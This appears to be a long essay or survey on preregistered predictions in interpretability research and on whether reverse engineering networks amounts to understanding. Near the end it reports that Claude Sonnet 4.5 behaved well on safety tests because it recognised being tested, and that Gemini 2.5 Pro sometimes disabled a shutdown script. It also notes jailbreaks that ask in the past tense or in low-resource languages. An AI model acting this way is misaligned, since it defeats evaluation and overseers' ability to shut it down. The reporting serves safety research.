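The assumption that a network ends up with one of two pure strategies may also fail on other tasks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), networks that could solve a task from either context or memory ended up combining the two, and one strategy could help another develop as well as compete with it. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can average the outputs of two strategies, but it has no term for one strategy speeding up the other.

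## Predictions registered in public before training

Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of one program by five when their formula didn't fit three of their conditions. They reported the change, and it may be justified, but those conditions no longer test the original formula. Registering a prediction rules out such changes because the threshold for failure is public before training starts.

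Publicly registering a prediction before training fixes how it will be tested and keeps it on record if it fails. Without registration, researchers can still make some of these choices later. The theory of belief states fixed the shape of the fractals in advance, for example, but the researchers could decide afterwards which layers to search and how close a match had to be. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions about which grammatical rules small language models would keep. Of these, 22 passed and 12 failed. They could not score the other 8 because a measurement or an edited training set had failed a validity check, also fixed in advance.

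### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation, which means building a theory to fit known data. Some have held that only predicted data can support a theory. Others, including John Maynard Keynes in 1921, thought that predicted and accommodated data support a theory equally. On this view, support depends only on the logical relation between theory and evidence, not on when someone thought of the theory. For example, Morwani and colleagues' proof that single-frequency waves give the largest margin would be the same if they had published it before anyone had seen those waves in a network.

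Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, where a theory fits the noise in a particular data set as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it will probably miss an eleventh by more than a straight line that misses every point slightly. We can't tell from a curve's fit to the first ten points alone whether the theorist overfitted, but overfitting is less likely if the curve also fits an eleventh point that the theorist hadn't seen.

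Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. A theorist who penalises complicated curves may lose nothing by seeing the data first. A later critic objects that their argument surprisingly implies a point in favour of accommodation, and that there is no good reason to believe one of the two claims about probability on which it rests.

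For neural networks, the two views are easier to reconcile than they sound. Morwani and colleagues' theorem has no parameters fitted to data, but they had to choose its assumptions, including neurons that square their inputs and an unusual measure of weight size. A theorist can adjust choices like these to match a known result, much like adjusting parameters, and readers rarely learn how many other combinations the theorist tried. Whether a proof was written before or after training doesn't affect its validity, but it does affect how confident a reader should be that the same assumptions will work for the next network.

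This would also explain why falsely claiming to have predicted something seems so serious, since the lie would be harmless if readers learned nothing from knowing that a prediction came before the data. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had, and quotes a 1982 comparison of such lies to fabricating results.

### Hypotheses that can fail

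In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition and convincing pictures. One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Other researchers had replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still drew nearly the same map. The maps looked right because they picked out edges, which people also notice.

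Morcos and Leavitt show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages, using neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves:

1. These neurons are the foundation of how the network works. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. If such neurons matter, we should find some. This could fail, but finding them wouldn't show that the network uses them.
3. If they are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower it.
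4. Removing the neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead relies on patterns spread across many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage.

The fourth version names an experiment, a rival explanation and the result expected under each explanation, so researchers could register it almost unchanged. Many claims about trained networks are still closer to the second version. In 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) was still proposing principles for inferring a network's mechanism from observations inside it.

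### Betting on a network that already existed

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), a researcher who writes as TurnTrout invited public forecasts about a network that steered a mouse through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese had always been in the top-right corner area. TurnTrout described the architecture and training, then asked readers to predict what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere and what researchers would find inside it.

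Readers had to give the probability that a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy, and two respondents answered 60% and 70%. They disagreed much more about whether researchers could easily send the mouse to chosen places by editing a small share of the activations by hand. One gave a 75% probability that this was impossible, and the other gave 7%.

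The forecasts were public and dated, but the network was already trained and TurnTrout's team had finished its first round of experiments. Its members wrote the questions knowing some of the answers, so the questions may have contained hints. One respondent had also talked to the team about its results. The exercise could show whose intuitions about networks were good, and TurnTrout wanted it to keep people from believing afterwards that they had known the results all along. But the team asked for probabilities without derivations, so a correct answer would be little evidence for or against any theory of training.

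### Two predictions committed before training

In June 2026, a researcher working alone published a study of small transformers in seven domains, including the board game Othello and the music of Bach. The study tested the rule that a network encodes a feature in its residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires that feature. To measure encoding, the researcher probed a trained network and an untrained one of the same design, then subtracted the untrained network's probe accuracy from the trained network's.

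The rule seemed to hold in domains where the researcher had registered no predictions. The gap was 0.344 for the state of the Othello board, which a player needs to find a legal move. It was 0.006 for the position of the beat within a bar of Bach, which the network apparently didn't need in order to predict the next pitch. For two further domains, the researcher committed numerical predictions to a public repository before training, using a gap of 0.10 as the threshold.

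The first task was finding a path through a maze. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on where the path began, so under the rule the network shouldn't encode the starting cell late in the path. A probe found the starting cell 20% of the time in the trained network and 5% of the time in the untrained one. The gap before rounding was 0.152, which exceeded the threshold, so the prediction failed. Without a threshold, this failure would have been easy to explain away because the probe was still wrong 80% of the time in the trained network.

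The researcher then weakened the rule. Under the new version, a network encodes a feature mainly because predicting the next token requires it, but also because of "carry-through", in which attention copies information forward from distinctive input positions whether or not it is useful. A feature that the network would have to compute rather than copy should still be absent if prediction doesn't require it.

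Four days after the first commit, the researcher registered a test of both parts on NASA's HTTP logs from the summer of 1995, which record requests to its web server. The size category of the first request is at a distinctive position, so the network should carry it forward. The network would have to count the large responses so far, and the researcher judged that it wouldn't need that number.

| Feature | Registered gap | Measured gap |
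|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of the maze | at most 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Size category of the first request | at least 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Number of large responses so far | at most 0.10 | 0.291 |

The last result might have reflected position in the session, because the number of large responses tends to rise as a session goes on and trained networks represent position more sharply than untrained ones. The researcher tested this by comparing only requests at the same position and by removing the effect of position statistically. Under the stricter check, the gap was still 0.220. The researcher hadn't registered these checks, but they could only have helped the prediction, which still failed.

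Changing the rule between tests was legitimate, because the researcher registered a new prediction for the revised version. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) did the same when one of its eight registered predictions failed. Its revised account led to a numerical prediction for another data set, which succeeded. In the repository study, carry-through has one real success, the first request. The researcher counts two, but the other is apparently the maze result that carry-through was invented to explain. The broader claim about usefulness failed all three of its registered tests. In the third, the network did not encode a measure of distance in the maze that the claim predicted it would.

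### How much the failures show

The study has not been peer reviewed, and its only author relied heavily on AI tools to write the code. Its main weakness is that the two registered domains, mazes and logs, had the poorest checks on whether the networks had learned their tasks. For Othello, the researcher measured how often the network chose a legal move. For the mazes and logs, the researcher only checked for overfitting and measured average prediction quality. On the logs, prediction quality was about the same for real and shuffled data, so there is little reason to think the network learned much from the order of requests. The researcher replies that comparing trained and untrained networks is informative either way. The comparison does show that training changed what a probe can read, but a rule about what a task requires is hard to test on a network that may not have learned the task.

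Predicting HTTP logs also isn't a formal task. No explicit rule determines the next request, so nobody can prove that the number of large responses is useless for predicting it. Someone who has downloaded several large files may be more likely to ask for another. The prediction could therefore have failed because of a wrong judgement about web traffic rather than a wrong rule about networks.

A formal task would remove that doubt, but the original rule could also fail there. A network that computes parity by counting encodes the number of ones, although the answer doesn't require it. The rule could hold only if training always found an algorithm that encodes nothing beyond what the answer requires. The researcher put the chance that carry-through would survive the next serious attempt to refute it at about 40%.

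### How few registered predictions there are

Registered predictions of mechanisms are rare, and most of the registered work on small transformers concerns behaviour. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained transformers on invented sentences in which objects with the same name always had the same shape. The registered hypothesis was that the transformers would extend this pattern to new names and score at least 15 percentage points above the chance level of 50%. They scored 50% to 52% over 120 runs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) derives a verdict of "easy" or "hard" for each task from each of several theories, which disagree about parity and about unlimited nesting of two bracket types. These verdicts are definite enough to register, but they concern generalisation and don't specify the algorithm a network will learn.

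*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to registering a prediction of a mechanism on a formal task. Howe trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages in which each symbol depended on the one before and some passages repeated. The repetition made induction heads useful, and the first half of an induction head is a head that attends to the previous token. Howe registered a prediction that this first half would form even in a language without repetition. It didn't form in any of ten networks. The highest scores for attention to the previous token were between 0.036 and 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. Howe concluded that attending to the previous token had no value because the current symbol already contained all the information the network could use.

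Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helped with prediction even without induction, and registered a prediction that the head would now form in networks that had no way to learn induction. It formed in all ten networks. Howe discloses that two earlier designs for this language had failed to create the intended conditions. The prediction still followed from an argument about what helps a network predict the data, though the first version of that argument had already failed publicly.

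Howe's main result is a forecast that the complete induction ability will appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after the score for the previous-token head passes 0.10. With the rule unchanged, the forecast held in all ten runs of a wider network and nine of ten runs on a new language. Halving the learning rate then made the delay 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability appears after about 1.19 times as many steps as the head. This held in five new runs. These forecasts need a partly trained network and use a circuit that researchers already knew from reverse engineering.

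Howe's predictions cover one component and its timing. Nobody seems to have registered a prediction of the complete algorithm for a formal task and then trained the networks to test it.

### What a good registration would contain

Li and colleagues' transformers used either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm to track three or five objects as they were reordered. Suppose a theorist has a reason to expect the associative algorithm for four objects.

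The registration should begin with the full training recipe, including the number of seeds, and the derivation with all its assumptions. It should also list the trained networks the theorist has already seen, so that readers can judge how much of the prediction comes from theory and how much from analogy. Here the list would include the published results for three and five objects.

The registration next specifies a measurement that should give different results for the two algorithms, such as Li and colleagues' patching test. This test changes the first reordering so that the total goes from even to odd, then replaces the vectors at the early positions of a specified middle layer with those from the unchanged run. This should restore the original answer in an associative network but not in a parity-associative one. The registration might count a restoration score above 0.8 as associative,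 a score below 0.2 as parity-associative and anything between as neither. Since seeds can lead to different algorithms, it also needs a threshold for the group, such as 15 of 20 networks.

The test must be able to fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a bracket-matching transformer, but built the explanation from that network's weights. As the paper acknowledges, three of the four tests therefore passed automatically on that network. The fourth missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. Cacioli had a similar problem with a criterion that compared two accuracies. Both were at chance, so meeting the criterion was uninformative.

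The researchers should test the measurement before relying on it. Li and Sreedhar registered a theory of how much support a rule needs to survive, but on web text their counting program missed every instance of one class of names, so the theory's failure was hard to interpret. For the four objects, the researchers could run the patching code on hand-built networks that use each algorithm. They should also specify a baseline. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about a hidden Markov source well, explaining 92.5% of the variance in the easiest setting, but trained networks had no reliable advantage over an untrained one. If the registered criterion had been only a good fit, this result would have counted as a success.

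A network should count in the test only if it has learned the task, for example by reaching 99% accuracy on new sequences. The registration should specify this requirement and how many networks may fail it before the whole test is void. It should also cover the measuring procedure as well as the thresholds. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) registered its thresholds but had no dated record of some details of the apparatus, so it doesn't claim that the apparatus was fully registered.

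Someone other than the researchers should hold the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) notes that its timestamped files are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. Git, the system behind most public code repositories, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies. Cacioli instead archived the training data and their checksums with the Open Science Framework, an outside service, before training began. It also helps to leave some trained networks unexamined. Li and Sreedhar did this with models trained on three extra seeds, so that a later prediction could still be tested against results nobody had seen.

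## Does reverse engineering without a predictive theory count as understanding?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network added numbers, but they couldn't predict which frequencies the next network would use. They understood very well how the network worked, but not why training had produced it. Much of the dispute over reverse engineering comes from treating these as one kind of understanding.

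### Two ways to ask why

Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input and asking why it developed that behaviour. They grant that the first question is useful, for example to companies that have to answer for their products, but think its scientific value is limited. In 1961 Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction in biology between the proximate causes of a trait, which lie in the workings of the body, and its ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history. A warbler flies south in late summer because shorter days and a cold front set off changes in its body, and also because insect-eating birds that stayed for the winter starved.

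For a network that adds modulo 113, the proximate answer is that it turns numbers into angles and combines them. An ultimate answer would explain why gradient descent favours weights that do this. The proximate answer would still be true if someone had set the weights by hand. The Tracr compiler does almost exactly that when it turns a RASP program, such as one that reverses a word, into a transformer. A theory of training can't explain the network, because nobody trained it, but anyone who reads the program can explain why it reverses the word.

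### Short recipes and long lists of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who read those lines understand them. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, so in a sense they have a complete description, but they can't use it to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least so far, people understand only what they can describe compactly, which for now includes the rules of learning but not the trained network.

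Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the point with games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a lot that matters. Networks that classify ordinary photographs seem more like Go, since researchers can't readily compress them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world itself, which contains many facts that no principle would let anyone derive. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song.

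This argument is much weaker for formal tasks. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models wherever the world is simple. The rule for adding modulo 113 fits on one line, as does the formula that Nanda and colleagues extracted. Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that success would be a language in which people could write a working network without training it. RASP and its compiler already provide this for tasks such as reversing a word. On tasks like these, the trained network can be as easy to describe as the code that trained it, so compactness gives no reason to prefer a theory of learning.

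### Stories about finished networks

Naomi Saphra objects to studying only finished networks because the resulting explanations may be false. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient (2023), she recalls that Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host. They had observed the behaviour correctly, but without knowing its evolutionary history they couldn't tell that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird. Saphra thinks researchers make the same mistake when they find a tidy attention pattern and assume that the network uses it.

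A pattern may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of image. This selectivity made them look like natural units of explanation, but Leavitt and Morcos later found that they harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues traced them to an early stage of training. The bracket networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket may be another case, since that rule also seems to have survived from early training.

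As a modest remedy, Saphra asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. In her own work, text classifiers trained with different seeds had formed clusters that generalised differently, and she worried that one cluster might be an earlier stage of another. As training continued, networks near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it, although some others moved to the cluster that generalised better.

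She later put the position more strongly, telling Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," an adaptation of the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about biology and evolution. In her essay, she proposes studying training only as a supplement to other methods, and accepts that researchers can find out which neurons respond to which properties of the input by studying the finished network alone.

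### A physics to support the biology

Simon and colleagues borrow Dobzhansky's line too, but they want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They think learning mechanics could support interpretability in two ways.

Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that a mechanism sits in identifiable parts of the network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when each assumption should hold. It could also explain why mechanisms form.

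Interpretability would in return give the theorists something definite to explain. This has already happened with modular addition, where Morwani, Kunin and Marchetti and their colleagues all set out to derive features that others had found by reverse engineering.

However, learning mechanics might not apply to the small networks that researchers train on formal tasks. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. A two-layer transformer trained on brackets is such a case, so their theory could succeed for realistic networks without predicting which algorithm that transformer will learn.

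According to Simon and colleagues, developmental interpretability has the same goal but uses different mathematics. It draws on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the parameters give the same result. With n training examples, the theory gives each region of possible weights a score of roughly

n L + λ log n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is small if many nearby weights do almost equally well. A Bayesian statistician, who updates a probability for every possible set of weights, would come to favour the region with the lowest score. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 5, while another has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10. The first has the lower score with 1,000 examples (about 545 against 569), but the second has the lower score with 10,000 (about 5,092 against 5,146). The preference switches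 at about 4,200 examples. Researchers in this field hope to recognise similar switches during training as the points at which new mechanisms form.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for memorising also weighs fit against complexity. Both describe an ideal statistician who considers all the options at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the weights. Showing that a network will switch when the statistician does therefore requires further evidence.

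*Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, a short profile of the field, describes the field's aim as predicting when dangerous abilities will emerge and intervening early. In a review, Kendiukhov (2025) uses "developmental interpretability" more broadly for research that applies tools such as probes and circuit analysis to the training process. Such research can describe how a mechanism develops without predicting anything.

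### Understanding a single checkpoint

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, defended the study of finished networks in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He described the core of the field as understanding a single checkpoint, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. He said that in the modular addition study he had worked hard to understand the final network, and then an understanding of what happened during training "just fell out". He thought some parts of a network might make sense only as leftovers from earlier in training, but he didn't know of a concrete example.

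Reverse engineering the network showed how the mechanism formed, but not why. Measures such as restricted loss can't explain why the network learned its particular frequencies, or why it used Fourier features at all.

Nanda also distinguished understanding from forecasting. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, reminded him of statistical physics because they average over a huge number of small interactions. He considered such forecasts important, but thought they didn't help him know whether a particular model was safe.

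Chris Olah, who worked with Nanda at Anthropic and helped found the field, has long compared neural networks to living things. In both, a simple process produces intricate structures, and researchers learn about them mainly by looking closely. Nanda made the same comparison in 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted interpretability to "basically do model biology" on worrying behaviour in real systems.

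By then he had become less ambitious. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as thinking the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up trying to completely reverse engineer networks. It now measures progress on concrete tasks related to the safety of advanced AI. The team says one obstacle to reverse engineering is that networks often compensate when a part is disabled.

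In the team's main example, from Anthropic, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on a set of safety tests because it had learned to recognise when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations by comparing one pair of prompts, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers repaired the test this way with only a very incomplete understanding of how the model worked.

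Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as divided between this pragmatic camp and an ambitious one that still hopes for a full explanatory theory. Google DeepMind's pragmatic team still wants an explanation to yield a falsifiable prediction when a project aims at understanding. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. This tested an explanation of an existing network without requiring a theory of how training had produced it.

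The team is also sceptical of toy models, because researchers can easily study quirks that don't carry over to larger systems. This is a different objection to work on formal tasks, and it would apply even to a perfect theory of how small networks learn to match brackets, unless the theory also worked for larger networks.

Biderman and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that many safety failures recur because developers try to repair models after training. For example, people have bypassed safety training by asking a forbidden question in the past tense, or in a language with little training data. Understanding the finished model better might help developers find such gaps, but they would need to understand training to prevent them.

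### Philosophers on explanation and mechanism

The view that understanding requires prediction has a precedent in philosophy. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, a full explanation of an event could have served as a prediction if someone had known it beforehand.

Later philosophers paid more attention to how biologists explain things. Machamer, Darden and Craver argued in 2000 that scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do, and how they are organised. Craver later proposed a two-part test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Interfering with the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change what the part does. In neural networks, researchers can test the first condition by ablation and patching,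 and the second by recording activations as the network runs.

Craver also distinguishes explanations of how something could work from explanations of how it actually works. A RASP program for sorting is only a possible explanation of a trained network that sorts until someone finds the same operations inside the network. Neither of Craver's standards requires knowing where the mechanism came from.

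Biderman and colleagues take a broader set of standards from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. By those standards, a good theory makes accurate predictions, doesn't contradict itself or other established theories, applies beyond the cases it was built for, makes few independent assumptions, and leads to new discoveries. They say most AI research isn't aimed at producing such theories.

The Fourier account of modular addition, however, does well by these standards. It fits the trained networks closely, needs few assumptions, and applies to other seeds and primes. It also led to a disputed account of how networks multiply elements of any finite group, and Exoo and colleagues used it to predict part of a new network. It would have these virtues even if nobody had derived it from training.

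### Anatomy before Darwin

William Harvey understood how the heart works, although he couldn't have predicted that animals would evolve one. He showed in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution, that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit. He calculated that the heart moves more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the same blood must return. He also tied off vessels in the arm to see where the blood collected. His account required tiny passages between arteries and veins, which he never saw but which Malpighi observed in 1661.

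Saphra concedes something similar when she writes that even to ancient people, "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The refrigerator is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cools the blood. An explanation of an organ's purpose can seem obvious and still be wrong, as his was. But experiments on brains and nerves corrected the mistake, not a theory of how brains evolved.

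Anatomy is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that understanding how a network works requires knowing why training produced it. It doesn't answer the second question, because Harvey's work can't explain why hearts exist.

One weakness of the comparison is that anatomists could safely assume the next human heart would work like the last one, while researchers can't assume this about networks. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed mechanisms in language models through training and across model sizes. The mechanisms stayed the same at a high level, but the parts that carried them out changed considerably. A correct account of one neuron may therefore describe only a single network. The bracket networks often differed from one another much more than these models did.

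### Descriptions that fit but are wrong

Two teams explained how networks multiply group elements, one with matrices and the other with cosets, and both accounts had experimental support. This is a good reason not to trust a description just because it fits. But a more detailed description and a stricter test of each account did most to resolve the disagreement, so a theory of training isn't the only thing that can help.

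Biderman and colleagues give further examples of misleading descriptions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features with only a few active at once, find plausible features even in networks with random weights. In the language model BERT, single neurons can seem to encode a simple concept only because researchers looked at a narrow set of texts. Researchers can detect both mistakes without a theory of training, the first by comparing the network with an untrained one and the second by testing it on different texts. Researchers first found by experiment that the neurons that respond to a single class of image did harm, and only later learned from the history of training why those neurons were there.

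Training can still provide evidence about how a finished network works. If a behaviour appears thousands of steps before the component that supposedly causes it, the explanation is probably wrong. According to Biderman and colleagues, Chen and colleagues went further by intervening during training. They noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves, and they confirmed that the representation caused the improvement by changing when it appeared.

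### Chance or ignorance

The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that we could have predicted anything we can explain. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so the syphilis explains it. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor who knows the cause still can't predict who will.

Something similar may be true of the GPT-2 models that learned to track permutations, which split about evenly between two algorithms. A theorist who understood their training very well might still only be able to give each algorithm a 50% chance.

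Training isn't fundamentally random, though, and a theorist who knew what to look for in the starting weights and the order of the data might do better than 50%. The rule from He and colleagues already does something like this by predicting a neuron's frequency from its starting weights. So we can't tell from a 50% forecast alone whether the outcome is practically unpredictable or the theory is missing something.

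One way to find out would be to retrain a network many times from almost the same starting weights, changing each weight only in its sixth decimal place. If the runs split between the algorithms as evenly as runs with new seeds do, then no realistic measurement of the weights would improve the forecast. If nearly all the runs learn the same algorithm, something about the starting weights or the order of the data determines the result, and a better theory could predict it.

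Forecasts of frequencies are harder to test than forecasts of a single outcome. If a theory predicts an even split and 14 of 20 networks learn the same algorithm, the theory may still be right, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Telling a 50% chance from a 60% chance with reasonable confidence takes nearly 200 networks.

A theory might also predict when chance will matter. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it. They use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though they can't calculate the turbulent fluid's path. The boundary that Gibson and colleagues found at about 94 Markov chains is a little like this. Well away from the boundary, the number of chains determined whether a network memorised first, but close to it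 the result depended on the random seed.

Chance therefore limits what we can demand of a theory of training, but it doesn't affect whether we understand a particular network. The algorithm a network uses is a fact about that network, even if many others learned different ones.

### Predicting by training a copy

Suppose someone predicts what any network will learn by training a copy with the same code, data and seed, reverse engineering it, and announcing the result before anyone trains the original. If the computation repeats exactly and they analyse the copy correctly, they will always be right. But they will have learned nothing about why training produces that mechanism, so predicting a mechanism in advance can't be enough for understanding.

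Biderman and colleagues similarly regard prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it. They add that someone could design a successful training procedure by trying enough variations, without knowing why it works.

Requiring that a prediction take less computation than the training would rule out training an exact copy of the network to see what it learns, but not training a smaller one. Size made little difference to which algorithm the permutation-tracking models learned, so a much smaller model might correctly predict a larger one's algorithm with less computation, but the person using it would still have no explanation.

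Another option is to require a derivation short enough for a person to follow, in the spirit of Lillicrap and Kording. This rules out copies of any size, because nobody can follow all the arithmetic of a training run. But it still allows a rule such as "the next network will learn whatever the last ten learned". That rule takes little compute and is often correct, but it gives no basis for predicting what a network will learn if the architecture or the data change.

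Kunin and colleagues' theory of modular addition does better, because it predicts a different order of learning when the strengths of the frequencies change. To show an understanding of training, then, a prediction should take less compute than the training run, come from a derivation people can follow, and stay correct when the training recipe changes within the limits of the theory.

Reverse engineering needs a similar standard. A complete list of a network's weights lets someone calculate its output for any input, but it explains the network no better than a copy explains training. Nobody could follow Huang and colleagues' unsimplified program for finding the most frequent symbol, which has 16 million lines. With the three-line version, a person can work out by hand what the network should do with a new string, then run the network to check.
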